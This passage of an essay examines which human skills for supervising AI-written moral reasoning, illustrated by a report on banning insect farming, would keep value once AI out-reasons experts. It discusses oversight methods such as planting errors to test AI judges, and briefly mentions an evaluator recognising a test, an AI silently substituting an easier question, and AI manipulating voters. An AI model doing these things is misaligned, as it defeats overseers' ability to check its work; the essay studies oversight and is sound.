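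This weakens the argument that facts about attitudes are easy to verify. Researchers can check what someone concludes next week, but nobody reflects under ideal conditions, and someone has to decide what those conditions are. For example, should Anna spend a year working on an insect farm, or would that bias her towards her colleagues? To answer, the AI would need to make the kind of value judgement it was trying to predict.

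How much room this leaves for human choice depends on how often careful reflection leads to different conclusions, which nobody knows. Researchers could begin to find out by having an AI record predictions of what each member of a group would conclude, then giving everyone several weeks with the same material in different orders. The predictions would have to stay secret, because hearing one may change what a person concludes. If the AI was usually right regardless of the order, Anna would have a good reason to reconsider when it disagreed with her.

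If realism is true, even a perfect prediction of Anna's final view would show only what Anna would think, and she might still be wrong.

### Seeing the reasons for oneself

Some philosophers think people should make their own moral judgements even when someone else could make them more accurately. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) considers a person who wonders whether eating meat is permissible. They could reasonably take a friend's word that animals can suffer. But many people find it odd to take a friend's word that eating animals is wrong, and to give up meat without knowing why it is wrong.

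Hills explains this in terms of moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation and give one in their own words. They can also work out the conclusion from the reasons and the reasons from the conclusion, both in that case and in similar ones. An official who understood why insect farming was wrong could judge whether the same reasons applied to shrimp farming, while one who had merely believed the AI would have to ask it again. People usually need practice to acquire these abilities, so an AI can't pass them on just by stating the answer.

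Hills also thinks that moral understanding affects how much credit an action deserves. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give the right change, one from duty and the other from self-interest. Hills adds a third who means well but gives the right change only because somebody told him to. In her view, his action isn't morally worthy, because he isn't responding to the reasons that make it right.

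Other philosophers think this is too hard on people who take advice. Markovits points out that a patient who takes medicine because a doctor recommended it seems to be acting for a good reason, and asks why moral advice should be different. Karen Jones describes Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. She thinks he should believe the women who tell him that certain men are sexist, even when he can't see why. Hills accepts that some people would do better to follow advice than their own poor judgement. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) agrees that understanding is worth more than mere knowledge, but denies that this is a reason to disregard reliable advice.

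The critics seem right about public decisions. If an AI reliably knew that a practice was causing terrible suffering, an official who let it continue until they understood the reasons themselves would be putting their own moral development ahead of the victims. Moral understanding also depends partly on accuracy, since on Hills's account nobody can understand why something is wrong unless it really is wrong.

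The experiments by Landes and colleagues suggest that having an AI explain its reasons is often not enough to give people both accuracy and understanding. Their British participants considered everyday choices between their own interests and other people's, and an AI adviser recommended the selfish option. It gave one group good reasons, another absurd reasons, and a third only a restatement of the dilemma. Participants thought more highly of the good reasons and said these had made them rethink more, but the good reasons persuaded them no more than the restatement did. Unsupported advice moved answers about seven points towards the AI's recommendation, while absurd reasons moved them about seven points away from it.

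The researchers concluded that people defer to an AI as long as its advice seems good enough. They studied ordinary people considering familiar dilemmas, though, and trained supervisors might pay more attention to the reasons behind the advice. If they didn't, they would gain little understanding from reading the AI's reports and would catch only its most obvious mistakes.

### Who gets to decide

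Another reason to involve people is that collective decisions need legitimacy. People often accept a law they disagree with if it came from a fair process in which they had a say. A farmer who loses a business to a ban on insect farming may never agree with the ban, but can campaign and vote to reverse it.

Legitimacy matters especially when informed people disagree. In the 2020 survey, 35 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that some flies are conscious, while 38 per cent rejected or leaned against it. When PhilPeople asked about eating animal products, 48 per cent thought it permissible to eat both meat and other animal products, 26 per cent favoured vegetarianism and 18 per cent veganism. A government that followed an AI's answer to such a question without a vote would impose a view that many thoughtful people reject.

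However, legitimacy may not require much human moral reasoning. A parliament could let an AI make certain choices, as many have let central banks set interest rates, and keep the power to end the arrangement. Voters and members of parliament don't need philosophical training to have a right to vote. So legitimacy is a better argument for keeping elected people in charge than for training experts to supervise AI.

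Some expertise may still be necessary. A vote gives a decision little legitimacy if an AI has manipulated the voters, and a parliament can't sensibly take back a power from an AI unless someone can tell when the AI is using it badly. But a fairly small number of skilled people could detect such manipulation and misuse for a whole country.

Somebody would have to choose those people, and the right choice depends on what moral truth is. If realism is true, a government should look for the most reliable judges, and their backgrounds matter only because people with similar backgrounds may make similar mistakes. If moral truths depend on attitudes, skilled judges from one culture could reason perfectly and still reach conclusions that other people would never endorse. The government would need supervisors who represented the public's different attitudes, or experts who could help other people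 work out what their values implied. The six people who rated critiques for Cooper and colleagues might be excellent supervisors if realism is true but much too narrow a group if moral truths depend on attitudes.

Carlsmith recognises that people might endorse different kinds of philosophy even after reflection. He compares the question of whose philosophy an AI should use to that of whose wishes it should follow, and doesn't try to answer either. An AI could report that Kantians, utilitarians and Confucians would reach different conclusions about insect farming, but people would still have to decide how to live together under one law.

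Insects would have no say even in a vote of all humanity. On many attitude-dependent views of ethics, whether their suffering matters depends on whether people would care about it after reflection. If moral realism is true, their suffering could matter even if nobody ever came to think so, and consulting more people might not reveal the mistake.

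## Which supervisory skills would keep their value?

The residual value of a supervisory skill is the share of its present usefulness that would remain if AI models came to reason about ethics better than any human expert. A skill that helps only because the person is more accurate than the AI would have almost no residual value. But a less accurate person can still be useful if their mistakes differ from the AI's, or if the question is partly about what that person values. The tasks involved in supervising the insect-farming report differ greatly in whether they depend on the person's greater accuracy, different mistakes, or values.

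### Surveying, objecting and checking

A supervisor today can improve the report by finding a study of insect pain that the model missed, but a model that had overtaken experts would rarely miss one. People would keep an advantage only where they knew something that nobody had written down, such as what a farm manager had told them in private. Even that advantage is probably shrinking. In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had beaten both people alone and the model alone. They suspect that many participants answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. That strategy helps less often as models learn more.

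Skill at generating objections would also lose value. Someone who thought of the fish-feed problem would usually find it already on the AI's list, along with a hundred others and an estimate of how much each one mattered. Today experts are still better than models at telling serious objections from trivial ones, but here we assume they have lost that lead too.

Checking inferences line by line would lose its value for a similar reason. A stronger reasoner would find a gap like the report's missing premise about state power before a person did, and with less effort. A person might catch an occasional slip, but would also raise many false alarms over steps they had misunderstood. The skill may still be worth learning as practice for other tasks, since someone who has never taken an argument apart will struggle to recognise when an AI has changed the question without saying so.

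### Setting the question and keeping it

Before commissioning the report, the ministry has to decide the scope of the question and what would count as a good answer. It could ask for the most probable conclusion or for a case that sceptical farmers could accept as fair, and a report that met one of these standards might fail the other.

This skill should last to some extent because a question isn't true or false, and what the ministry wants to find out depends partly on what it cares about. A better reasoner can still point out that a question is confused or that answering it won't help. The AI could also interview the minister, predict which question she would later be glad to have asked, and draft it better than she could. She would then only have to choose between drafts, which takes much less skill than writing them. If she always approved the first one, she would add almost nothing.

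Questions can also change while someone is working on them. Suppose the ministry asks whether it should ban insect farming, and the AI restates this as whether insect farming causes more suffering than it prevents. The second question is easier to research, and the AI might answer it very well in two hundred pages without considering what a government may forbid. A supervisor can notice this by comparing the two questions, without following the two hundred pages. The comparison doesn't get harder as the AI becomes more capable, and the ministry is usually the best authority on what it meant.

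People don't always know what they meant, though, and a good restatement can feel like what they had been trying to say. A second AI could also spot most substitutions. The human check would be more reliable if the ministry wrote down beforehand what it would do after each possible answer. The AI has answered a different question if learning that the farms cause more suffering than they prevent would not be enough for the minister to ban them.

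### What a weaker but independent judge adds

Some supervisors could write down their own verdicts before seeing the report. For example, they might each rate the fish-feed objection and say whether a farm that kills larvae painlessly does anything wrong. These independent reference judgements would be less accurate than the AI's, but a standard mathematical result shows how much they could still add.

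Suppose several judges answer a yes-or-no question, "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, and the judges' mistakes are independent. The most accurate way to combine their answers is a weighted vote in which a judge with accuracy p gets the weight

ln(p / (1 − p)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, its weight is ln 19, or 2.94. If the human is right 70 per cent of the time, theirs is ln 2.33, or 0.85. (As before, the accuracies are only illustrative.) The human therefore never outvotes even one AI. At these accuracies, it would take four people who all disagreed with it.

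The human does decide the result when two equally good AIs disagree, because the AIs' votes cancel out. Two independent AIs with 95 per cent accuracy would disagree on 9.5 per cent of questions, and the human would choose correctly on 70 per cent of those. This would raise overall accuracy from 95 to 96.9 per cent. But replacing the human with a third independent AI of the same accuracy would raise it to 99.3 per cent, so the ministry would want the human's vote only if it couldn't get such an AI.

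A human's casting vote may well add little to the accuracy of two AIs, since today's leading models share many of their errors. Suppose the correlation between the two AIs' errors is 0.56, as Hossain and colleagues found for three strong AI judges. The AIs then disagree on only 4.2 per cent of questions, and both are wrong on 2.9 per cent. The human's vote raises accuracy to just 95.8 per cent, because it is seldom needed and can't correct the errors the AIs share. When the AIs agree, their combined weight should fall from 5.89 to 3.46, so five dissenting people could outvote them instead of seven, though one person still couldn't.

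Human dissent is more useful as a reason to check again than as a vote. If an AI is right 95 per cent of the time and a human 70 per cent, they will disagree on an average of 32 questions out of a hundred, including 3.5 of the five that the AI gets wrong. Rechecking those 32 answers would therefore cover 70 per cent of the AI's errors. This works just as well if a thousand AIs share the error, provided the human doesn't. Although the human's vote is less useful when AIs make the same errors, the human's warning is more useful because the other AIs won't flag them.

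About nine in ten alarms would be false, and rechecking is pointless if the same AI just repeats its reasoning. The ministry would need a different kind of check, such as an expert panel or a search for the exact premise on which the human and the AI disagree.

Developers might eventually train AIs to make different mistakes from each other, which would remove much of the need for human dissent, but they would also have to stop the AIs from influencing one another. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, had language models judge moral dilemmas, read arguments from three other copies of the same model, and judge again. The more capable models kept their judgments when two of the three copies disagreed with them but changed them when all three did. An AI dissenter is therefore least likely to persist when every other AI is wrong, which is when its dissent would matter most. Collecting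 each AI's verdict separately would help, as it does with people.

People can also supply useful judgements without knowing the right answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates an AI's accuracy on tasks too broad for any one expert, using labels that only identify wrong answers. Suppose each question has four options, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If the experts rule out the AI's answer 5 per cent of the time, the AI is wrong about 15 per cent of the time, because an expert rules out a given wrong answer only one time in three. A fisheries scientist and a lawyer could each reject some claims about a ban on insect farming, even if neither could judge the whole case. The method depends on the experts being right about what they reject, and it is easier to be confident of that for claims about fish or law than for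 moral claims.

### Testing the evaluators

A supervisor can test the AI evaluators that judge the report instead of judging it directly. The supervisor might change "trillions" to "millions" in one copy and add to another the false claim that fish farms never use insects as feed. If the evaluators approve the altered copies, their approval of the original is weak evidence of its quality. The supervisor could also run a blind test by submitting the same argument twice, once under a philosopher's name and once under a model's, to see whether the score changes.

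A weaker party can test a stronger evaluator by planting errors for it to find, because whoever plants an error knows where it is, even if they could never have found it themselves. This provides a few known answers in a subject that otherwise lacks them. However, people can plant only the kinds of mistake they can think of, and they would struggle to plant a false moral premise when they disagree about which premises are false. A stronger evaluator might also recognise a planted error as a test. AI would probably take over writing the errors, since a stronger reasoner could make them subtler. People could still keep the list of planted errors and decide how many misses to tolerate, which requires honesty and good record-keeping more than philosophical talent.

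Auditing doesn't come naturally, even to people who know the subject. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most of the experts asked to oversee an AI that graded students' tests started grading the tests by hand and comparing their marks with the AI's. Some then proposed concentrating on cases where they expected the AI to do worse, such as unusual answers and tests with zero or full marks. Regrading everything by hand makes sense while the supervisor is the better grader. Once the AI is better, a difference between the two marks would usually mean that the supervisor had made a mistake.

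### Reporting values without copying the AI's

The insect-farming report also requires knowing how much people would give up to avoid a small chance of causing enormous suffering. If ethical answers depend partly on human attitudes, or if a law needs the endorsement of those who live under it, a person can help answer this question without being a good reasoner. An AI might predict what people would say on reflection, but someone would have to check at least some of its predictions against real people's considered views. Those views would be a poor check if people had adopted them from the AI.

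People seem to adopt an AI's moral views quite easily. In an experiment by Landes and colleagues, 189 British adults received advice on everyday choices, such as whether to honour a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after a stranger offered $300. Some believed the advice came from GPT-4o, and others believed it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the advice was equally persuasive from either source.

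Their next experiment is more worrying. The researchers had 490 people put questions to an AI adviser that gave either useful or ridiculous answers. The ridiculous adviser told one person with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance. People noticed that it was unreliable and rated it far lower, but when it then gave sensible-sounding advice about a dilemma, it was no less persuasive than the useful one.

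Researchers disagree about whether an AI's reasons add to its influence. *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, supports the finding by Landes and colleagues that reasons add nothing to a bare recommendation, whether people think the adviser is a chatbot or a human. But *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* found that reasons mattered a great deal. Participants in Russia heard answers to trolley-style dilemmas from either a group of actors or a supposed AI, which was really a set of recordings in a robotic voice. Most of the answers went against what people there usually think. The AI had much less influence than the group when it gave only its answers, but about as much when it added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. The results may differ because people want reasons for a shocking answer but not for an ordinary one. The Russian study's description of how it scored conformity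 is hard to follow, so its result deserves less weight than the other two.

In the same experiment, participants gave each answer aloud and also wrote it on a form. In the human group, 56 per cent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 per cent among those who heard the AI's reasons. Apparently, people pretended to agree with the humans but were convinced by the AI. A secret ballot would therefore protect members of an ethics panel from social pressure, but not from the AI's influence. To guard against that, they would have to record their views before reading the report.

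### Knowing when to withhold acceptance

An official who has read the report can also say "not yet", perhaps because the whole case rests on a disputed premise about sentience, because a ban would be hard to reverse, or because nobody has tested the evaluators that approved the report. Someone has to make this decision without relying entirely on the AI, because letting the AI decide when it should be trusted assumes that it is trustworthy.

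An AI could do much of this work by reporting how sure it was of each premise. If its probabilities were accurate, the official could wait whenever they were too low. But nobody can check the probabilities it assigns to moral claims, so the official would still have to decide how much to trust them.

The official also needs to know how far to trust their own judgement. A well-calibrated person who feels 70 per cent sure is right 70 per cent of the time. Calibration is hard to teach, and telling people whether each answer was right doesn't improve it. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an unusual success. 300 novices looked at pictures of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each showed a type linked to cancer. They practised with an AI that was right 94 per cent of the time and then worked alone. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which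 were too cautious for such an accurate system. Another saw corrected probabilities, mostly close to 0 or 100 per cent, and a third saw only the AI's yes-or-no answers.

Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, where 0 is perfect, but their accuracy improved no more than the other groups'. They seem mainly to have learned to be less certain overall. That would help a supervisor whom the AI had overtaken, but it would not tell them which reports to reject. The result also suggests that an AI that states its confidence accurately may be a bad example to follow for people who are right less often than it is.

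The table gives rough estimates of how much of each skill's value would remain:

| Skill | What a person could still contribute | What AI could take over | Residual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveying literature | Facts that nobody has written down | Almost everything | Very low |
| Generating objections | A rare point that every AI misses | Almost everything | Low |
| Checking inferences | A rare catch among many false alarms | Almost everything | Low |
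| Setting the question and standard | A choice that depends on what people want to know | Drafting the options | Medium |
| Checking a restated question | Knowledge of what they meant | A first comparison | High |
| Auditing evaluators | A secret list of planted errors | Writing subtler errors | Medium to high |
| Independent reference judgements | Mistakes unlike the AI's | Dissent, if AIs become less alike | Medium |
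| Reporting considered values | Their own values | Predicting the answer | High, if recorded before the AI's advice |
| Withholding acceptance | A decision that doesn't presuppose trust in the AI | Estimating uncertainty | Medium |

### Useful work for the weaker party

Economists have a more general reason to expect that people would still have useful work to do. In 1817 David Ricardo argued that two countries can both gain from trade even if one makes everything with less labour. That country should concentrate on the goods where its advantage is greatest, and the other on the goods where its disadvantage is smallest. Economists call these goods each country's comparative advantage.

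Suppose that in an hour an AI can either analyse 100 objections or check 50 restated questions, while a person can analyse one objection or check five questions. The AI is better at both, but in the time it takes to check one question it could analyse two objections, whereas a person could analyse only a fifth of one. Everyone is better off if the people do the checking, because ten people can check 50 questions in an hour and free the AI to spend that hour analysing 100 objections.

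This argument holds only while AI is scarce. If the ministry can rent another hour of AI for less than it pays ten people, it has no economic reason to employ them. Explaining its work to people may also take up some of the AI's time. AI could stay scarce for a while, because demand for the best models may grow as fast as the supply of computing power, but human work may not remain worth its cost.

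A more serious objection is that Ricardo's argument assumes that all work adds something. A slow weaver still produces some cloth, but a supervisor who overrules a better reasoner can do harm, as the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest. *Confirmation bias* reports a similar result. In that study, 192 people answered hard questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an artificial language. They could question GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and knew that it was usually right. They were right 55 per cent of the time before talking to it and 71 per cent afterwards, but the model's own first answers were right 75 per cent of the time.

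Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but they also relied on it less overall, and their total accuracy was not clearly higher. In a second experiment, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. So asking supervisors to be more sceptical, or to do more research, won't necessarily help them.

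Comparative advantage is therefore a better argument for some supervisory tasks than for others. A badly designed planted error or a false alarm wastes time, but a mistaken veto replaces a better judgement with a worse one. A veto might still be worth keeping for decisions that are hard to undo, where wrongly going ahead is much worse than wrongly waiting. Banning insect farms may not be such a decision, because if the report is right, trillions of insects may suffer while the official hesitates.

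### Can people learn these skills?

The most encouraging evidence about teaching is for the kind of skill that AI is most likely to take over. In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) studied 105 first-year students at Princeton who spent twelve weeks diagramming the arguments in philosophy papers, with weekly individual feedback. On logic questions from the American law school admission test, these students improved by 2.6 correct answers, compared with 0.5 for 56 students who didn't take the course. The researchers couldn't assign students at random, and those who took the course had lower starting scores. Adjusting for that difference reduced the course's advantage to about 1.5 answers.

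Prinzing and Vazquez (2025), in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, used records from more than 600,000 American students. Students who chose philosophy started with better verbal skills, but after adjusting for such differences, they finished with higher scores in verbal and logical reasoning than students of any other subject. Some unmeasured difference between the students could explain part of this. Both studies suggest that people can learn to reason better, which is valuable now but would matter less once AI reasoned better than they do.

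Training people to find errors in other people's work has had smaller effects. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* pools ten randomised trials. In the one that counted errors, trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 out of nine, and untrained reviewers found 2.7. Training had little or no effect on ratings of the reviews. Most of the training was brief, so a full degree might do more. But a supervisor who missed almost two thirds of the errors in a human-written paper would not be much protection against errors in a paper written by a superhuman AI.

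Knowing how AI works doesn't reliably protect people from its mistakes either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the rest. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, but it didn't prevent the 12-point gap between the groups.

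Teaching people to resist persuasion looks more promising. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had people play the part of a language model in training, predicting words and choosing the answers that human raters would reward. Others watched a video about the history of AI. A chatbot then tried to persuade participants to donate to charity, hand over money for no good reason, or book a particular hotel. Among 274 participants, the odds of being persuaded were 42 per cent lower for those who did the role-play, although the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about two thirds.

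Good judgement takes more than resistance, since a person who rejects everything will also reject good advice. The role-play group were less likely to give to the swindler, but also less likely to give to charity. Other teaching may make people more selective. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) cites a study by Chiang and Yin in which people who had learned about machine learning relied on models that performed well but didn't trust flawed output.

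*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends scoring people's responses to correct and incorrect AI output separately, which is necessary to tell selectivity from general suspicion. In one of its studies, adding an explanation to the AI's answer made people more confident but not more accurate. In another, which used logic questions from the law school admission test, people who saw explanations had both the highest rate of agreement when the AI was right and the highest rate of successful correction when it was wrong. A method that works for one kind of question may therefore fail for another, so people who supervise ethical inquiry would need to be tested on ethical arguments.

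Researchers could build such a test from reports like the one on insect farming. They would leave some reports intact and alter others by changing a figure, removing a premise or swapping the question for a similar one. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would take a course in auditing and checking questions, and then everyone would decide which reports to accept. The researchers could repeat the test with reports from each new generation of models. If the trained group's advantage shrank as the models improved, the rate of decline would be the first direct measurement of how long these skills keep their value.

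## How should effort be divided now?

Nobody has run that test yet, so universities and funders have to decide what to pay for without knowing how long supervisory skills will stay useful. A simple model can at least show when that uncertainty matters most.

### When training pays off

Suppose it takes L years to train a supervisor, AI overtakes experts in year T, and a funder cares about the next H years. A year of the supervisor's work is worth 1 before overtaking and r afterwards, where r is the residual value of their skills. The training is then worth

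max(0, T − L) + r(H − max(T, L)).

The first term counts the years between the end of training and overtaking, and is zero if overtaking comes first. The second term counts the years left after both, at the reduced value. (If experts keep their lead for the whole period, T equals H.) These are the results for two years of training and a ten-year horizon:

| Year of overtaking | Value of training | If r = 0.1 | If r = 0.5 |
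|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8r | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 3 + 5r | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 6 + 2r | 6.2 | 7.0 |

The numbers are only illustrative, but residual value matters most when AI overtakes experts early. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the training five times as valuable if this happens in year 2, but only 13 per cent more valuable if it happens in year 8. Someone who expects AI to overtake experts soon should therefore teach skills that are likely to last, such as noticing when an AI has changed the question. Those who expect it later can pay for general training in moral philosophy and worry less about which parts will stay useful.

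Long training does badly in this model. A six-year doctorate is worth 4r whether overtaking comes in year 2 or year 5, because the student graduates after it in both cases. If overtaking comes in year 5, hiring someone who is already a philosopher and needs only three months to learn how AI judges go wrong is worth 4.75 + 5r. Even a three-month course that gave officials a quarter of a philosopher's skill would then be worth more than the doctorate if r were below about 0.43.

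The model also assumes that r can't be negative, which may overstate the value of training. Supervisors who keep overruling a better reasoner do harm. If r is −0.25 and AI overtakes the supervisors in year 2, two years of training would be worth −2. An employer could prevent this by removing the supervisors' veto in time, but would have to know that AI had overtaken them.

A bigger omission is that the model counts only what supervisors do themselves. Developers can also use supervisors' ratings to train AI judges and to find out how those judges go wrong.

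### What human ratings add to AI judges

Recchia and his colleagues ran the experiments in *Confirmation bias* partly to learn how the most successful human judges work. They suggest training models to imitate those judges, which could give later models better feedback. Skilled supervisors could then still influence later models after their own supervision stops being useful.

Human ratings can also correct an AI judge that has a known bias. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives an invented example in which a student wants an app to give its users shorter, plainer feedback. The student's AI judge favors length, so it gives the shorter version a lower score. More ratings from the same judge would repeat the mistake, but a random sample of human ratings shows how far off the judge's scores are.

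The same correction would work for moral arguments. Suppose an AI judge gives 1,000 reports an average score of 0.70, and experts then rate 50 of them picked at random. On those 50, the judge's average is 0.72 and the experts' is 0.60, so the judge's scores are 0.12 too high on average. Subtracting 0.12 from 0.70 gives a corrected average of 0.58 for all 1,000. This works however biased the judge is, as long as the sample is random and the human ratings are good.

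Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how to plan such a study. An AI rates everything, and people rate a part of it, concentrating on the kinds of material where the AI predicts their ratings poorly. How much human work this saves depends on ρ, the correlation between the AI's ratings and people's. By a standard result in statistics, if the AI has rated a very large number of items, the number of human ratings needed to estimate an average is proportional to 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.8, 36 human ratings are as informative as 100 would be without the AI, and with a correlation of 0.3, it takes 91. AI judges therefore save experts a lot of time on familiar questions but very little on new ones.

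This check is needed even when an AI judge is consistent. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small AI judges gave almost the same scores every time, but their scores correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

All these methods rely on human ratings being better than the AI's. If AI overtook experts, correcting its scores towards theirs would make the scores worse, at least on questions whose answers don't depend on human attitudes. Expert ratings are therefore most useful for this purpose before AI overtakes experts, which is a reason to collect them soon.

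According to *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, if larger models learn more from each example, developers may also do best to buy far fewer ratings than they use today, but better and much more expensive ones. A million dollars buys a million ratings at $1 each or a thousand at $1,000 each, and $1,000 could pay for several specialists to spend hours arguing about one critique. In that case, demand for excellent judges would grow even as demand for ordinary raters fell.

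### What the proposals would pay for

Carlsmith would start by collecting the best available examples of human philosophy, and then try to go beyond them. He especially wants examples on topics such as manipulation, where an AI's mistakes could be disastrous. Records of people extending a concept to a new case while making a real decision would suit him better than academic papers. An AI might learn more from a record of how an inspector decided whether a new way of killing crabs was cruel than from another article defining cruelty. He would also train AIs in related skills, including legal reasoning and a good forecaster's humility, and have top experts evaluate philosophy they could not have written.

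The rest of his list depends less on experts. It includes scalable oversight, tools for seeing how an AI reached its conclusion, and studies of what AIs conclude when they reflect on their own moral frameworks in a contained setting. AIs would help with every step. Since he worries more about AIs' disposition than their capability, he has more reason to value the studies of their behaviour than another set of well-rated essays.

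Chris Leong, another winner of the AI Impacts competition, relies even more on people. In *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, he favours training models to imitate people whom an AI company considers wise. Someone would have to choose those people, and the models would probably pick up their blind spots too.

Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, think the profession has a duty to get involved. Their argument, slightly simplified, is this:

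1. AI tools would make philosophers better at finding objections, errors and relevant literature, and so help philosophy to progress.
2. Useful tools of this kind will probably exist within a decade.
3. They will be much less useful unless philosophers help to develop them.
4. Philosophers should put effort into a method in proportion to the progress it can bring.
5. So philosophers should put significant effort into such tools now, and use them as soon as they exist.

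The 2023 paper's prediction about timing has already come true. Current models can summarise a literature, suggest objections, and outline how a Platonist would reply. The premise that the tools need philosophers is doubtful. Clay and Ontiveros argue that somebody has to check whether one claim supports another, and they imagine a system in which philosophers submit sets of claims and rules of inference for other philosophers to review. They compare this to a person choosing between moves that a chess program suggests, a role that chess players later lost almost entirely.

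Clay and Ontiveros say explicitly that they are writing about tools for human philosophers, not about superintelligent ones. Their argument is good for the years before AI overtakes human philosophers, but it barely covers the years after. They also don't want philosophers to drop everything else. They place the duty on the profession as a whole and would put work on AI tools on a par with established fields such as ethics.

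The model above measures progress mainly by how many true beliefs philosophers hold. Seth Lazar, who edits a new Oxford series on the philosophy of AI, says philosophical progress is about more than accumulating true claims (quoted in Weinberg 2026, *New*). He thinks the series' annual conference is especially important now that an AI can write a superficially plausible philosophy paper in one attempt. If he is right, training philosophers has a value that the model leaves out, but that value gives a ministry no extra reason to have them supervise its AI.

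Recchia's prize essay, *Should we just be building more datasets?*, makes the more limited case that adding specialised work to a general method usually helps "at least for a while", though he accepts that general improvements in AI usually beat specialised work in the end. Deep Blue, for example, combined brute calculation with extensive knowledge from human experts. That approach didn't last, but it was the best way to win at chess when IBM used it.

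He would build collections of flawed arguments, with the flaws marked, to teach models to find false statements and arguments that mislead by leaving facts out. Other examples would contain a harmful side effect that is easy to miss. A business plan might involve buying a modest-sounding quantity of a rare mineral that is nearly the whole world supply, which would make some cancer treatments scarce. To produce difficult examples efficiently, researchers could ask a model to insert errors into correct arguments and keep the arguments whose errors it then fails to detect.

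Recchia also wants models to recognise that an argument has gone wrong even when they can't find the faulty step. Someone who solves an equation can check the answer by substituting it back in. A philosopher can similarly test a principle on a case that played no part in the argument for it, but a counterintuitive result doesn't prove the argument is mistaken, because the intuition could be wrong instead.

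In comments published by AI Impacts, the judges agreed that this is worth doing. Bradford Saad liked that philosophers could already help build such datasets. Linh Chi Nguyen, who also rated critiques for Cooper and colleagues, thought success would depend on exactly what went into the data, and that the essay didn't say enough about this. The dataset of rated critiques partly addresses her concern.

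Recchia's follow-up shows how much work remains. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had experts mark errors in long answers about medicine, mathematics, science, coding, law and Lojban, an invented language. Accurate labels of this kind proved slow and expensive to produce, and none of the material is about ethics. The paper also points out that most research on oversight measures only whether a judge rejected a flawed answer, not whether the judge found the real flaw. A supervisor who rejected the report on insect farming because it was too long would therefore count as successful.

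People who expect AI to become good at philosophy by default see less reason to fund any of this. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes whether the technical problem will solve itself from whether the social one will. Even if a model became an excellent moral philosopher without special effort, a minister would still need a reason to trust it, such as an audit or a track record. So competence by default would weaken the case for funding work to make AIs better at ethics much more than the case for testing how good they are.

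### Where the money has been going

Recent grants have mostly funded philosophy about AI, with much less going to checking philosophy done by AI. The largest recently announced grant is a $5.3 million donation to the London School of Economics, which Weinberg (2026) describes in *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives*. It funds a research group that will study which problems matter most, with an emphasis on the effects of AI, and how to compare the interests of humans, animals and perhaps artificial beings. Its members might therefore one day be good judges of a report on insect farming.

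Longview Philanthropy is funding work on whether AIs could be conscious and how people should treat them if so. Its grants typically range from $50,000 to $2 million, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Longview Philanthropy Opens Applications for Digital Minds Research, AI Ethics Grants*. Longview also offers fellowships for people building careers in the field. Schmidt Sciences asked in 2026 for projects that pair humanities scholars with AI researchers.

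Teaching also receives funding. The University of Notre Dame received $2.04 million to help academics develop courses on human flourishing in the age of AI (Heinzekehr, *John Templeton Foundation awards Institute for Ethics and the Common Good*). The summer programme for graduate students that Northeastern University described has a new grant of $580,000 and takes about ten doctoral students a year (Weinberg (2026), *Philosophers Win Grant to Continue Philosophy of AI Summer Graduate Training Program*). This programme comes closest to the cheap option in the model.

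By contrast, the *AI Philosophy Competition*, which directly tests how well AIs do philosophy, offers $11,000 in prizes, and the donation to the London School of Economics is about 480 times as large. These are only examples, and AI companies may well spend far more on evaluation without announcing it. Still, an outside funder could probably make a bigger difference by spending a small sum on testing than on another research centre.

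The Marc Sanders Foundation's new prize in philosophy of mind may provide another inexpensive test. Weinberg (2026) explains in *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027* that entrants may use AI but must remove anything from their essays that would reveal whether they did. If the foundation later compared the scores of essays written with and without AI, it would have a blind comparison, although entrants would have chosen for themselves whether to use AI.

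### Five projects compared

A funder could support long specialist training, short courses in judging, expert-rated datasets, AI critics, or tests of AI judges. The short courses have the least certain benefits. The most encouraging recent evidence for them comes from *Critical thinking classes can reduce common biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026), which found that one class reduced four common errors, including mistaking correlation for causation and overlooking other uses of the same resources. The effects were larger than 0.8 standard deviations and lasted at least 16 months. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.8 standard deviations puts the average trained student ahead of about 79 per cent of untrained ones.

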